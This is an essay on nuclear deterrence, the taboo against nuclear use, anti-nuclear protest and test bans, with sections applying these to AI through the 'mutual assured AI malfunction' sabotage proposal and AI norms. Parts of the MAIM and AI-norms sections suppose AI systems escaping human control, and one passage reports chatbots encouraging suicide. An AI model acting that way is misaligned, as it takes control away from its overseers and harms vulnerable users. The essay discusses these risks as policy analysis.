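More generally, if the attacker aims k warheads at each of N silos, and each warhead has a probability p of destroying its target, N(1 − p)ᵏ missiles survive on average. This assumes that the warheads fail independently. In practice the first explosion might destroy the second warhead, or one fault might make both miss, and then more missiles would survive. The defender might also launch before the warheads arrive.

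If every missile carries one warhead, the attacker uses up 2,000 missiles to destroy 960. An attacker with only 1,000 missiles could aim one at each silo, which would leave the victim with 200 missiles and the attacker with none. If every missile instead carries ten independently aimed warheads, the attacker needs only 200 missiles to deliver 2,000 warheads, and it keeps 800 missiles with 8,000 warheads. The victim's 40 surviving missiles still carry 400 warheads, which may be enough to deter, but each side has a strong reason to strike first in a crisis. This is why the two governments later tried to limit missiles with multiple warheads.

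Cutting the number of missiles can also make a first strike easier. In *The strategy of conflict* (1960), Schelling starts from the number of missiles that a country needs to have left after an attack. If it needs 100, and each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying its target, an attacker has to fire 200 missiles to reduce a force of 200 to that level, 800 to reduce a force of 400, and 2,400 to reduce a force of 800. The larger the defending force, the more an attacker has to outnumber it. Two small, equal arsenals may therefore be less stable than two large ones.

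Submarines favour the defender because they are hard to find and so hard to target. The United States had 41 missile submarines by 1967, each with 16 missiles. With half of them at sea, about 320 missiles would survive however accurate the Soviet warheads were. Early submarine missiles were also too inaccurate to destroy silos, so they were useful for retaliation but not for disarming an enemy. Current American submarine missiles are accurate enough to destroy silos as well.

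*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a game-theory paper, puts the value of a second strike into a formula. Let V be what an attacker would gain by disarming its rival, π the probability that it succeeds, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of the attack. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), attacking pays only if V is greater than

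V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If I is small, an attacker with a 90% chance of success needs a gain worth only a ninth of the damage it risks, while one with a 10% chance needs a gain worth nine times the damage. Submarines push π, the chance of success, towards zero, so almost no gain is large enough to justify an attack.

### Assured destruction and the real war plans

In the 1960s, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara tried to decide how much retaliatory power was enough to deter a Soviet attack. By 1968 his standard, lowered from earlier versions, was that American forces should be able to absorb a surprise attack and still kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. He chose levels beyond which more weapons would add little damage. Two of his officials, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, later published the estimates in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). By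 these estimates, 400 one-megaton warheads would kill 30% of the population and destroy 76% of industry, and doubling the number to 800 would raise those figures to only 39% and 77%. McNamara used such figures to resist requests for more missiles.

When two rivals can both do this, neither can attack without being destroyed, a situation called mutual assured destruction. Donald Brennan, a strategist who wanted missile defences, popularised the acronym MAD to ridicule the idea.

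The actual war plans were quite different. Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983) describes the first joint American plan, which took effect in 1961. At full strength, it would have sent more than 3,000 weapons against about 1,000 targets in the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe, and killed an estimated 285 million people in the Soviet Union and China alone. McNamara then asked for options that spared cities. Even after he began to talk publicly about assured destruction, planners aimed most weapons at military targets. He used that standard to tell Congress how many weapons to buy, not to tell the military where to aim them. By 1980, the list of possible targets had grown to about 40,000. Soviet planners also prepared to attack missiles and command posts. Both countries were vulnerable to retaliation, but neither planned its forces as if it accepted that vulnerability.

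### Did deterrence keep the peace?

The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other openly, and no two nuclear powers have fought an all-out war. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whose plan for AI is modelled partly on mutual assured destruction (MAD), write in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that MAD prevented catastrophic conflict for decades. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is evidence both for and against this claim.

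After American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, President Kennedy's military chiefs urged him to bomb the island and then invade. They did not know that Soviet forces there already had close to a hundred short-range nuclear weapons. Kennedy chose a naval blockade. Khrushchev removed the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Both leaders were afraid of nuclear war and looked for a way out, as the theory predicts. The United States had many times more nuclear weapons, but the chance that even a few Soviet ones would get through was enough to make Kennedy cautious. This suggests that McNamara's standard was much higher than deterrence needed.

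But Kennedy and Khrushchev did not fully control their own forces. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission. The same day, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing it had a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's exhausted captain reportedly wanted to fire, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, calmed him down, though accounts differ. Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even.

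Machines caused two later scares. On 9 November 1979, screens at the American early-warning headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet attack because a training program had got into the live system. Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars, found no missiles and called off the alert after about six minutes. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm because he doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had fooled the satellites. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation, so war might have been avoided even if he had reported an attack.

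Schelling had explained in *The strategy of conflict* why such errors are hard to avoid. A warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane, and for a given amount of money, making one mistake less likely makes the other more likely. The safest answer is weapons that do not need to be used in a hurry, which Schelling also recommended in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*. Countries that plan to launch on warning, before enemy missiles land, give up some of this safety. Their leaders might have only minutes to decide, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*.

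The American, Chinese and Russian militaries are now adding AI to their command systems to process information faster. Petrov trusted his own judgement over a machine's analysis, but in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball warns that leaders under stress tend to do the opposite.

It is difficult to say how safe deterrence was because there is only one history to look at, and a full-scale war would have left few people to study the question. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb 77 years ago. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the chance of getting this far without one would have been 0.99⁷⁷, or about 46%. At 3.8% a year, it would still have been 5%. The record is consistent with a system that was almost perfectly safe and with one that was slightly more likely than not to have failed by now.

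The peace has other possible explanations. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that the memory of two world wars and general satisfaction with the postwar settlement would have prevented a third even without nuclear weapons. Aaron Clauset, who studied wars between states since 1823, found in 2018 that the peace would have to last at least another century before it stood out statistically from the earlier pattern. Nuclear weapons have also not prevented smaller wars between the states that have them. India and Pakistan fought in the mountains of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested bombs.

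Leaders' behaviour is better evidence of whether deterrence worked than the absence of war. Soviet pilots secretly fought Americans in the Korean War in planes with Chinese and North Korean markings, partly to avoid a wider war, and Kennedy and Khrushchev both gave up things they wanted during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. Deterrence probably made a deliberate war between the superpowers much less likely. It also created a risk of accidental war, and nobody knows how much that risk offset the benefit.

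### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence for the race to superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the first country with superintelligence might develop weapons that could disable its rivals' nuclear forces, or might lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Its rivals would fear both outcomes, so they would act before the project was finished. They could begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres, and finally fire missiles at them or attack other targets. A government that expected this would not try to dominate the world through AI.

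Hendrycks and his co-authors expect this situation to arise by itself, but they think governments should make it more stable. Governments could agree on the steps of escalation, build data centres away from cities and allow inspections. They should also avoid protecting AI projects so well that rivals can no longer sabotage them. The authors compare this restraint to the 1972 treaty on missile defences, which left each side's cities open to retaliation.

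In April 2025, AI policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney compared the proposal with nuclear deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. The table lists the seven conditions that they say made MAD work.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | A nuclear attack | No single step; progress is gradual |
| Visible breach | Missiles can be seen in time to react | Data centres might be hidden, and abilities are hard to judge |
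| Known attacker | Usually obvious | AI could disguise the source of an attack |
| Forces survive a first strike | Very likely | Unclear |
| Retaliation works | Very likely | Sabotage might fail or only cause delay |
| Weapon stays under control | Warheads do not act by themselves | AI systems might escape control |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know the rules | Few governments accept the idea yet |

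In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that countries using MAIM would act before an attack, as the United States has done against Iran's nuclear programme, so critics should not judge it by the standards of retaliation. They say the threat can work even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage, because developers would still expect to lose their projects. They want the arrangement to last only some years, until governments can build something more stable.

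This answers the point about attribution, but it gives up what made nuclear deterrence relatively safe. A country with submarines at sea can wait out a false alarm because it could still retaliate after a real attack. Under MAIM a country has to act on suspicion, because if it waits too long it may have no effective reply. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* makes the same contrast: the loser of a race to human-level AI has no second strike. The loser also suffers if the winner loses control of its system. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this instability comes from the race itself and would exist without their proposal. They are right that governments would be tempted to sabotage each other anyway, but that means MAIM describes a danger more than a stable peace.

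### Seeing the threat in time

MAIM depends on countries knowing what their rivals are doing. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold applies to AI the two mistakes that Schelling saw in warning systems. The United States might misread China's stockpiling of chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack needlessly, or it might miss a new training method and do nothing. Chips and buildings are easiest to count, but progress also comes from better algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised many American officials in January 2025. Spying on a rival to judge its progress can also look like stealing its technology.

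Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest drawing the red line at a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. Hendrycks and Khoja think such a project would need months or years to reach superintelligence, which would give rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) considers it plausible that the process would be too fast to detect and stop. He adds that AI takes over research gradually, so a government could always claim that it had not quite crossed the line. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that red lines need not be precise, since no rival has taken down the American power grid even though Washington has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response.

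The power grid is a weak comparison because everyone would notice if it went down, whereas a fully automated laboratory looks much like a partly automated one from outside. A vague red line can deter a government that knows it is doing something provocative, but the other side can also more easily mistake ordinary work for a breach. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage would persuade countries to accept them. Abecassis points out that this argument is circular, because a country must be able to detect a breach before it can threaten to punish one.

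### Whether sabotage would be enough

Nuclear retaliation destroys cities, while sabotage may only slow an AI project. According to Abecassis, developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to a saved copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably destroyed only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued, but more slowly.

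*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a review of the proposal by RAND researchers, raises a related problem about incentives. Hendrycks and Khoja quote its objection that halting a project is about as bad for a country as having it sabotaged. The country loses the project either way, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat of sabotage would still be useful, because a country that continued would have to spend heavily on protection, and if it refused to negotiate, its rivals would know its intentions.

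A country hit by a more severe attack would lose more than its AI project, but threats of such attacks are harder to believe. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Schelling and Ellsberg studied this problem, and the escalation steps in MAIM are a version of Schelling's answer, in which each step adds some risk without making a war certain. That answer depends on both sides being able to stop partway. Kluth's September 2026 column, *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, compares the AI race to Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other until one swerves.

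*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage, only missiles would be left to deter them. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore want AI projects to stay somewhat vulnerable, but they also want to keep AI out of the hands of terrorists. These aims can conflict because a company that protects its weights from thieves will often be harder for a rival government to sabotage too.

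AI meets some of the conditions that made nuclear deterrence possible. Only a few countries can build the most advanced systems, the largest data centres are visible and hard to move, and the United States and China both have capable spies and hackers. Both would also suffer if either lost control of a superintelligence. But AI lacks an obvious trigger, a punishment that reliably works, and a secure force that lets a frightened government wait.

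The first two gaps might shrink if the trigger came earlier. Abecassis suggests drawing the red line at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which are easier to monitor than automated research. The last gap would remain, but there would be more time to check a suspicion before acting on it. However, governments now treat large data centres as normal investments. A threat to bomb one would be hard to believe until both sides agreed that building it was dangerous, and by then they might be able to negotiate a limit instead.

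## Did moral norms and public protest restrain nuclear weapons?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. Fear of retaliation can explain why the United States and the Soviet Union never used nuclear weapons on each other, but not why nuclear states have also held back against opponents who had none. The United States lost a war in Vietnam and the Soviet Union lost one in Afghanistan. China fought Vietnam in 1979, and Britain fought Argentina in 1982. Russia has made nuclear threats during its war in Ukraine since 2022 but has not carried them out.

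### A taboo or a habit

In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a moral prohibition on the first use of nuclear weapons developed after 1945 and came to bind American leaders through public opinion at home, the views of allies and other governments, and the leaders' own consciences. Truman told officials in 1948 that the bomb was not a military weapon because it wiped out "women and children and unarmed people".

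During the Korean War, Truman told reporters in November 1950 that using the bomb was under "active consideration", and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington within days to object. American commanders also had practical doubts, because they saw few good targets in Korea and wanted to save a limited stockpile for a war in Europe. Eisenhower was more willing to use the bomb. In March 1953 he and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons "would have to be destroyed", according to National Security Council minutes. This is some of Tannenwald's best evidence, because Eisenhower and Dulles disliked the norm but still treated it as an obstacle. In May they approved plans that allowed for nuclear weapons if the war expanded, but the fighting ended in July.

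In Vietnam, General William Westmoreland started planning for possible nuclear use in early 1968, when his troops were under siege at Khe Sanh. President Johnson ordered him to stop. Two years earlier, four physicists had written a secret study for the Pentagon, which found that nuclear weapons would do little good against scattered troops in forests, and that American bases would be very vulnerable if the Soviet Union or China gave the other side similar weapons. The physicists opposed nuclear use but kept to military arguments. Historians therefore have to be careful with such documents, since officials may give practical reasons for a decision they also favour on moral grounds.

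Before the 1991 Gulf War, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked for a study of nuclear options against Iraq. General Colin Powell, then the top U.S. military officer, wrote in his memoirs that destroying a single Iraqi division spread out in the desert would have taken a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. President George H. W. Bush had privately decided not to use them even if Iraq used chemical weapons. Tannenwald thinks the taboo had become so strong by then that officials hardly took the option seriously.

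In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), T. V. Paul prefers the word "tradition" to "taboo", because breaking a taboo should be almost unthinkable and leaders have often considered and threatened nuclear use. He argues that they held back mainly because using nuclear weapons would have badly damaged their country's reputation, and that each decision not to use them made the next one easier. Other sceptics give morality an even smaller role. They argue that conventional weapons could usually do the job, and that leaders feared setting a precedent that might one day encourage an attack on their own country.

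In Korea, Vietnam and Iraq, leaders had both moral and military reasons not to use nuclear weapons, so those wars don't settle the argument. The best test would be a war in which a nuclear strike offered a large military advantage and no risk of retaliation. Leaders have rarely faced that choice, so researchers have put it to the public in surveys.

### What the surveys found

Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published the first major experiment, *Atomic Aversion*, in 2013. Their American respondents read an invented news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in Syria and the US military compared a conventional strike with a nuclear one. Both would kill about 1,000 civilians. The nuclear strike always had a 90% chance of success, while the conventional strike's chance varied at random between groups. When both had a 90% chance, about 19% of respondents preferred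 the nuclear strike. That share rose to nearly 40% when the conventional strike had a 70% chance, and to just over half when it had a 45% chance. Those who opposed nuclear use mostly feared that it would encourage other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. This supports Paul's account more than Tannenwald's.

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino gave survey respondents a modern version of Truman's 1945 choice. In the scenario, Iran sinks an American aircraft carrier and the United States invades. Respondents could choose to continue the ground war, in which about 20,000 more American soldiers would die, or to bomb the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender.

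| Version of the story | Share preferring to bomb Mashhad |
|---|---|
| Nuclear strike that kills 100,000 civilians | 56% |
| Nuclear strike that kills 2 million civilians | 48% |
| Conventional bombing that kills 100,000 civilians | 67% |
| Nuclear strike that kills 100,000, with a compromise peace also on offer | 40% |

About 60% said they would approve if the president ordered the nuclear strike, whether it killed 100,000 people or 2 million. More people chose the conventional bombing, which shows some public aversion to nuclear weapons, but a taboo would produce a gap much larger than 11 points.

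Later studies have qualified these results without overturning them. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022) found that many people in Britain, France and Israel, like many Americans, were willing to approve nuclear strikes. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery (2020) repeated part of the Iran survey and found less support for killing civilians when they first prompted people to think about the laws of war. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells (2021) found that vivid information about what a nuclear explosion does to people also reduced support.

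These surveys measure first reactions to a short fictional scenario, and respondents know that nobody will die. They also provide little evidence about the people who would make the decision. Reid Pauly (2018) studied records of American war games and found that the officials and military officers playing out crises were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. If leaders feel the norm more strongly than voters, public opinion may be a weak safeguard in a war that is going badly, because a president who wanted to use a nuclear weapon could probably win majority support, at least at first.

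### Fallout and Ban the Bomb

Hiroshima did not by itself create the norm against using nuclear weapons. In August 1945, 85% of Americans approved of the bombing, and in 1955 Eisenhower still said publicly that he saw no reason not to use small nuclear weapons as one would use a bullet. Tannenwald gives protest movements much of the credit for changing this attitude.

The first mass movement against nuclear weapons began after an accident. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. The explosion yielded 15 megatons, about two and a half times what the bomb's designers had predicted, and dropped radioactive ash on Marshall Islanders and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The boat's radio operator died that September. Women in a Tokyo suburb started a petition against hydrogen bombs, and by August 1955 it had more than 30 million signatures,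 equal to over a third of Japan's population. Protesters in the United States also demanded an end to testing, especially after scientists found radioactive strontium from fallout in children's teeth. In November 1961 the group Women Strike for Peace organized protests by about 50,000 women in 60 cities, by its own count.

The evidence that these protests affected policy is fairly good. In 1958, shortly before he suspended American tests, Eisenhower told officials that world opinion did more than thermonuclear weapons to oblige the United States to follow certain policies. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later gave protest groups and the chemist Linus Pauling the main credit for moving Kennedy towards the 1963 treaty that ended atmospheric testing by its members. But public interest fell sharply once the fallout stopped, even though tests continued underground.

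The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, founded in Britain in 1958, wanted Britain to give up its nuclear weapons whatever other countries did. Its Easter marches between London and the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston began with a few thousand people, and by the early 1960s perhaps 100,000 came to the closing rally. The Labour Party conference voted for the policy in 1960 and reversed itself a year later. In 1962 the Conservative government arranged to buy American Polaris missiles for its submarines, and Britain still has nuclear weapons.

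Protest against the Vietnam War may have restrained nuclear use more directly. In 1969 Nixon secretly threatened North Vietnam with a major escalation by 1 November, and his staff considered nuclear options. About two million Americans joined demonstrations on 15 October. Nixon dropped the plan, and in his memoirs he blamed the protests for undermining his ultimatum. He had other reasons too, including doubts among his advisers that the attack would work.

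### The Freeze

In 1980 the American defence researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The proposal, known as the Freeze, was simple enough to put on a ballot and did not require either country to disarm first. On 12 June 1982 up to a million people marched in New York to support it, and that November voters approved it in eight of the nine states that voted on it. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution for the Freeze in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149. Three weeks later the House voted to fund the MX, a new missile with ten warheads, and the Senate rejected the Freeze that autumn. In Western Europe, two to three million people protested in October 1983 against new American missiles, which began to arrive the next month.

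The two governments never adopted the Freeze, but the movement affected what President Ronald Reagan said. In an April 1982 radio address he told people protesting against nuclear war "I'm with you", and said such a war could not be won and must never be fought. Congress later limited the MX to 50 missiles instead of the 200 first planned, although disputes over where to put them also contributed. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf (1998) found that protest had helped push several American governments into arms talks. It is harder to show that the Freeze produced the treaties of the late 1980s, because by then Mikhail Gorbachev led the Soviet Union and wanted deep cuts.

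### The Ban Treaty

The most recent campaign, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), tried to write the norm into law. It began in Australia in 2007, worked with governments that had no nuclear weapons, and emphasised what the weapons do to people. In July 2017, 122 countries voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and ICAN won that year's Nobel Peace Prize. The treaty took effect in January 2021. Members may not develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or allow others to station them on their territory. They must also help victims of past use and testing, according to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*.

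By 30 November 2026 the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons had 75 members, and another 26 countries had signed but not ratified it (ABC Color's *Guterres alerta de aumento de riesgo nuclear* (2026)). It had 73 members in February 2025, so growth has nearly stopped. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, nor has any NATO member. Japan did not attend the first review conference even as an observer, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, although its atomic bomb survivors' organisation won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2024.

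The nuclear weapons ban treaty's first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026 under a South African president. Delegates were to agree on a five-year action plan, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026), and were still meeting on 4 December, the last scheduled day. On 3 December the General Assembly voted 124 to 44, with 13 abstentions, to urge more countries to join the treaty. All nine nuclear states voted against, according to *核禁条約参加呼びかけ* (2026) in しんぶん赤旗, the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper. A similar resolution had won 124 votes in a UN committee in October 2022, according to ICAN's *States reaffirm support for nuclear weapons ban treaty at UN First Committee* (2022).

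Even supporters of disarmament find the results disappointing. In the Arms Control Association's statement to the conference, *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), Libby Flatoff credited the treaty with reinforcing norms against nuclear threats, use and testing, but said it had "not put adequate pressure on the nuclear weapon states" to disarm. The treaty binds only its members, which had already given up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

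### Norms and protest around AI

The closest thing to a nuclear norm for AI is the principle that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed on 16 November 2024. Their statement is not a treaty and has no verification. A UN committee later voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, according to the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

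Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the final decision to use nuclear weapons, but militaries want AI mostly for the steps before that decision. The commander of American nuclear forces said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to his command's mission, as Daryl Kimball reports in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). A president could make the decision personally and still depend almost entirely on AI for information about what is happening.

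Other campaigns want to stop the most advanced AI systems from being built. More than 200 prominent people launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025, asking governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that they would never allow. The *Statement on Superintelligence* followed a month later and gathered more than 100,000 signatures. In a poll that its organisers published, 64% of American adults wanted no superintelligence until it was proven safe, or none ever. The nuclear surveys are a reason to treat this figure with caution, because Americans also dislike nuclear weapons in general, but many changed their minds when the weapon offered an advantage. A better poll would ask whether people still wanted to stop superintelligence if China were about to build it first, or if it might cure cancer.

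Street protest against AI is small. PauseAI, which a Dutch software developer founded in 2023, and the American group Stop AI have picketed company offices, and a few activists went on hunger strike outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind in September 2025. About sixty people protested at DeepMind's London office that June. There is little sign that these protests have changed any company's plans. Local campaigns against data centres have had more effect. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks them, estimated that they helped block or delay $98 billion worth of projects in the second quarter of 2025. Residents complain mostly about electricity prices, water and noise, just as many people in the 1950s objected to fallout in their children's milk more than to the bomb. The fallout protests stopped the tests that spread fallout, but weapons development continued with underground tests.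 Opposition to data centres could similarly move AI development elsewhere without slowing it much.

The norm against nuclear weapons drew on victims of Hiroshima whom people could see and hear. Setsuko Thurlow, a 94-year-old survivor of the bombing, spoke at the opening of the review conference and called nuclear deterrence "utter insanity", according to Jiji Press' *Hibakusha Calls for Continued Efforts for N-Arms Abolition*. Superintelligence has no survivors to testify, and if its critics are right about the danger, a disaster might leave none. Governments have acted faster where AI has already harmed identifiable people. After several teenagers who had confided in chatbots killed themselves, their parents testified to Congress, and in October 2025 California passed a law requiring companion chatbots to have safeguards against encouraging suicide.

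The nuclear norm is also unusually clear. Schelling argued that countries can easily agree on a rule of no nuclear weapons without negotiating, whereas a rule that allows a few small ones invites arguments about how many and how small. Everyone would know if a country broke the nuclear rule, but the path to superintelligence has no such obvious step, which also weakens deterrence in AI. An agreed limit on computing power would be clearer, but it would lack the moral force that Hiroshima gave the nuclear norm, because nothing terrible has happened at any particular number of operations.

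The strongest nuclear norm is against using the weapons, and nine states have kept theirs while observing it. People who want to prevent superintelligence need a norm against building it, since a system that escapes human control could do harm without anyone deciding to use it. The British disarmament movement of 1958 and the campaign for the Ban Treaty asked for something similar, but neither has yet persuaded a nuclear-armed government to give up its weapons. The nuclear precedent better supports norms against particular uses of AI, such as letting it launch nuclear weapons.

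## Did banning nuclear tests slow the development of weapons?

Governments signed three main treaties against nuclear testing, in 1963, 1974 and 1996. The first ended most of the fallout that people had protested, but it hardly slowed the United States and the Soviet Union, which moved their tests underground. The near-total halt in testing since the 1990s has probably restrained newer nuclear powers more than older ones.

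### What a test tells a designer

Gun-type bombs can be built without a nuclear test. The United States dropped one, Little Boy, on Hiroshima without testing the design first, and South Africa later built six without exploding any. The United States tested the implosion design at Trinity because it was much less certain to work.

Modern warheads leave less room for error. To save weight, designers use little plutonium and "boost" it with heavy hydrogen gas inside the core. Fission heats the gas until its atoms fuse, releasing neutrons that split more plutonium. In a thermonuclear weapon, radiation from this first explosion must then compress and ignite a separate fusion stage before the bomb blows itself apart. If the boost falls a little short, the fusion stage may not ignite.

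Instruments near a test record how fast the reaction grew and which parts of the bomb worked. In 1954, American designers underestimated the yield of one bomb and, within weeks, overestimated that of another. The first, Bravo, exploded far more powerfully than expected because they had assumed that one form of lithium in its fuel would contribute almost nothing. The second, Koon, was expected to yield a megaton but produced about a tenth of that because its fusion stage heated up too early.

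### Three inspections or seven

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing while they negotiated a permanent ban. All three rushed to carry out more tests in the two months before the talks began. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) recounts that experts from both sides had estimated that 170 control posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit some of the suspicious sites.

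The United States usually asked for 20 inspections a year, which were meant to cover a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. The US Air Force had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes the Soviet Union had. Soviet negotiators correctly challenged its numbers, but the work was so secret that the mistake took years to become known.

The Soviet Union broke the moratorium in September 1961, and the two superpowers exploded more than 200 weapons in the next sixteen months. After the Cuban missile crisis, both leaders wanted an agreement. On 19 December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting what he took to be an American offer of two to four inspections a year. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, insisted that he had said eight to ten, of which only two had to be in areas without earthquakes. Dean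 had spoken informally to a Soviet deputy foreign minister, with no interpreter present.

The misunderstanding left Soviet leaders feeling "hoodwinked" when Kennedy rejected three inspections, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* on a report by Norman Cousins, an American editor who visited Moscow that month. A Soviet official told Cousins that Khrushchev had been sure that three inspections and three automatic seismic stations would satisfy Washington. The official also claimed that Kennedy's own science adviser had said two or three inspections would be enough.

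By March 1963 the United States had lowered its demand to seven inspections, The Harvard Crimson reported at the time, and the Soviet Union would not accept more than three. Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how inspections would work. Both sides' official figures were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could tolerate. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that no seismologist had produced either number.

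Suppose a country secretly carries out five tests in a year, each of which looks like an earthquake. If N tremors look suspicious that year and inspectors visit n of the sites, chosen at random, their chance of catching at least one test is roughly 1 − (1 − n/N)⁵.

| Visits a year | 100 suspicious tremors | 30 suspicious tremors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 41% |
| 7 | 30% | 74% |
| 20 | 67% | over 99% |

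The figure of 30 tremors is only an illustration, but it shows why the number of earthquakes mattered, since three inspections among 30 tremors would have been a better safeguard than seven among 100. Real inspectors would also have done better than chance, because they could have used intelligence reports to decide where to look. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that any inspection system could be reliable, and Teller argued that a country could muffle an explosion.

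Khrushchev was worried about what else inspectors might find. In July 1962 the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, reported that Khrushchev was "obsessed with idea we want to locate his missiles", according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. If so, even one visit carried a risk for him that better seismology could not remove.

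Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections when the final talks opened in Moscow in July 1963. Within ten days, the negotiators agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Other countries could detect such tests from outside Soviet territory, so the negotiators did not have to agree on a number of inspections. The US Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19.

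### Underground

The treaty was a success for public health. Burr and Montford cite a government study that tentatively linked fallout to more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. The average person's yearly radiation dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at about a twentieth of the natural background and had fallen by more than 95% by 2000. France and China refused to sign, and China went on testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

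It did not reduce the number of tests, as the standard counts show. They leave out American tests held jointly with Britain.

| | Tests up to the end of 1962 | Average a year | Tests from 1964 to the last one | Average a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 300 (from 1945) | 17 | 683 (to 1992) | 24 |
| Soviet Union | 221 (from 1949) | 16 | 494 (to 1990) | 18 |

About two-thirds of each country's tests came after the treaty. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission began preparing larger underground tests in August 1963, before the Senate voted on the treaty, and the Joint Chiefs had made continued testing a condition of their support. Designers could no longer study how explosions high in the atmosphere affect radar and missiles, which mattered for missile defence, but they otherwise made great progress. The W88, an American submarine warhead introduced in the late 1980s, has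 about thirty times the explosive power of Little Boy at less than a tenth of the weight.

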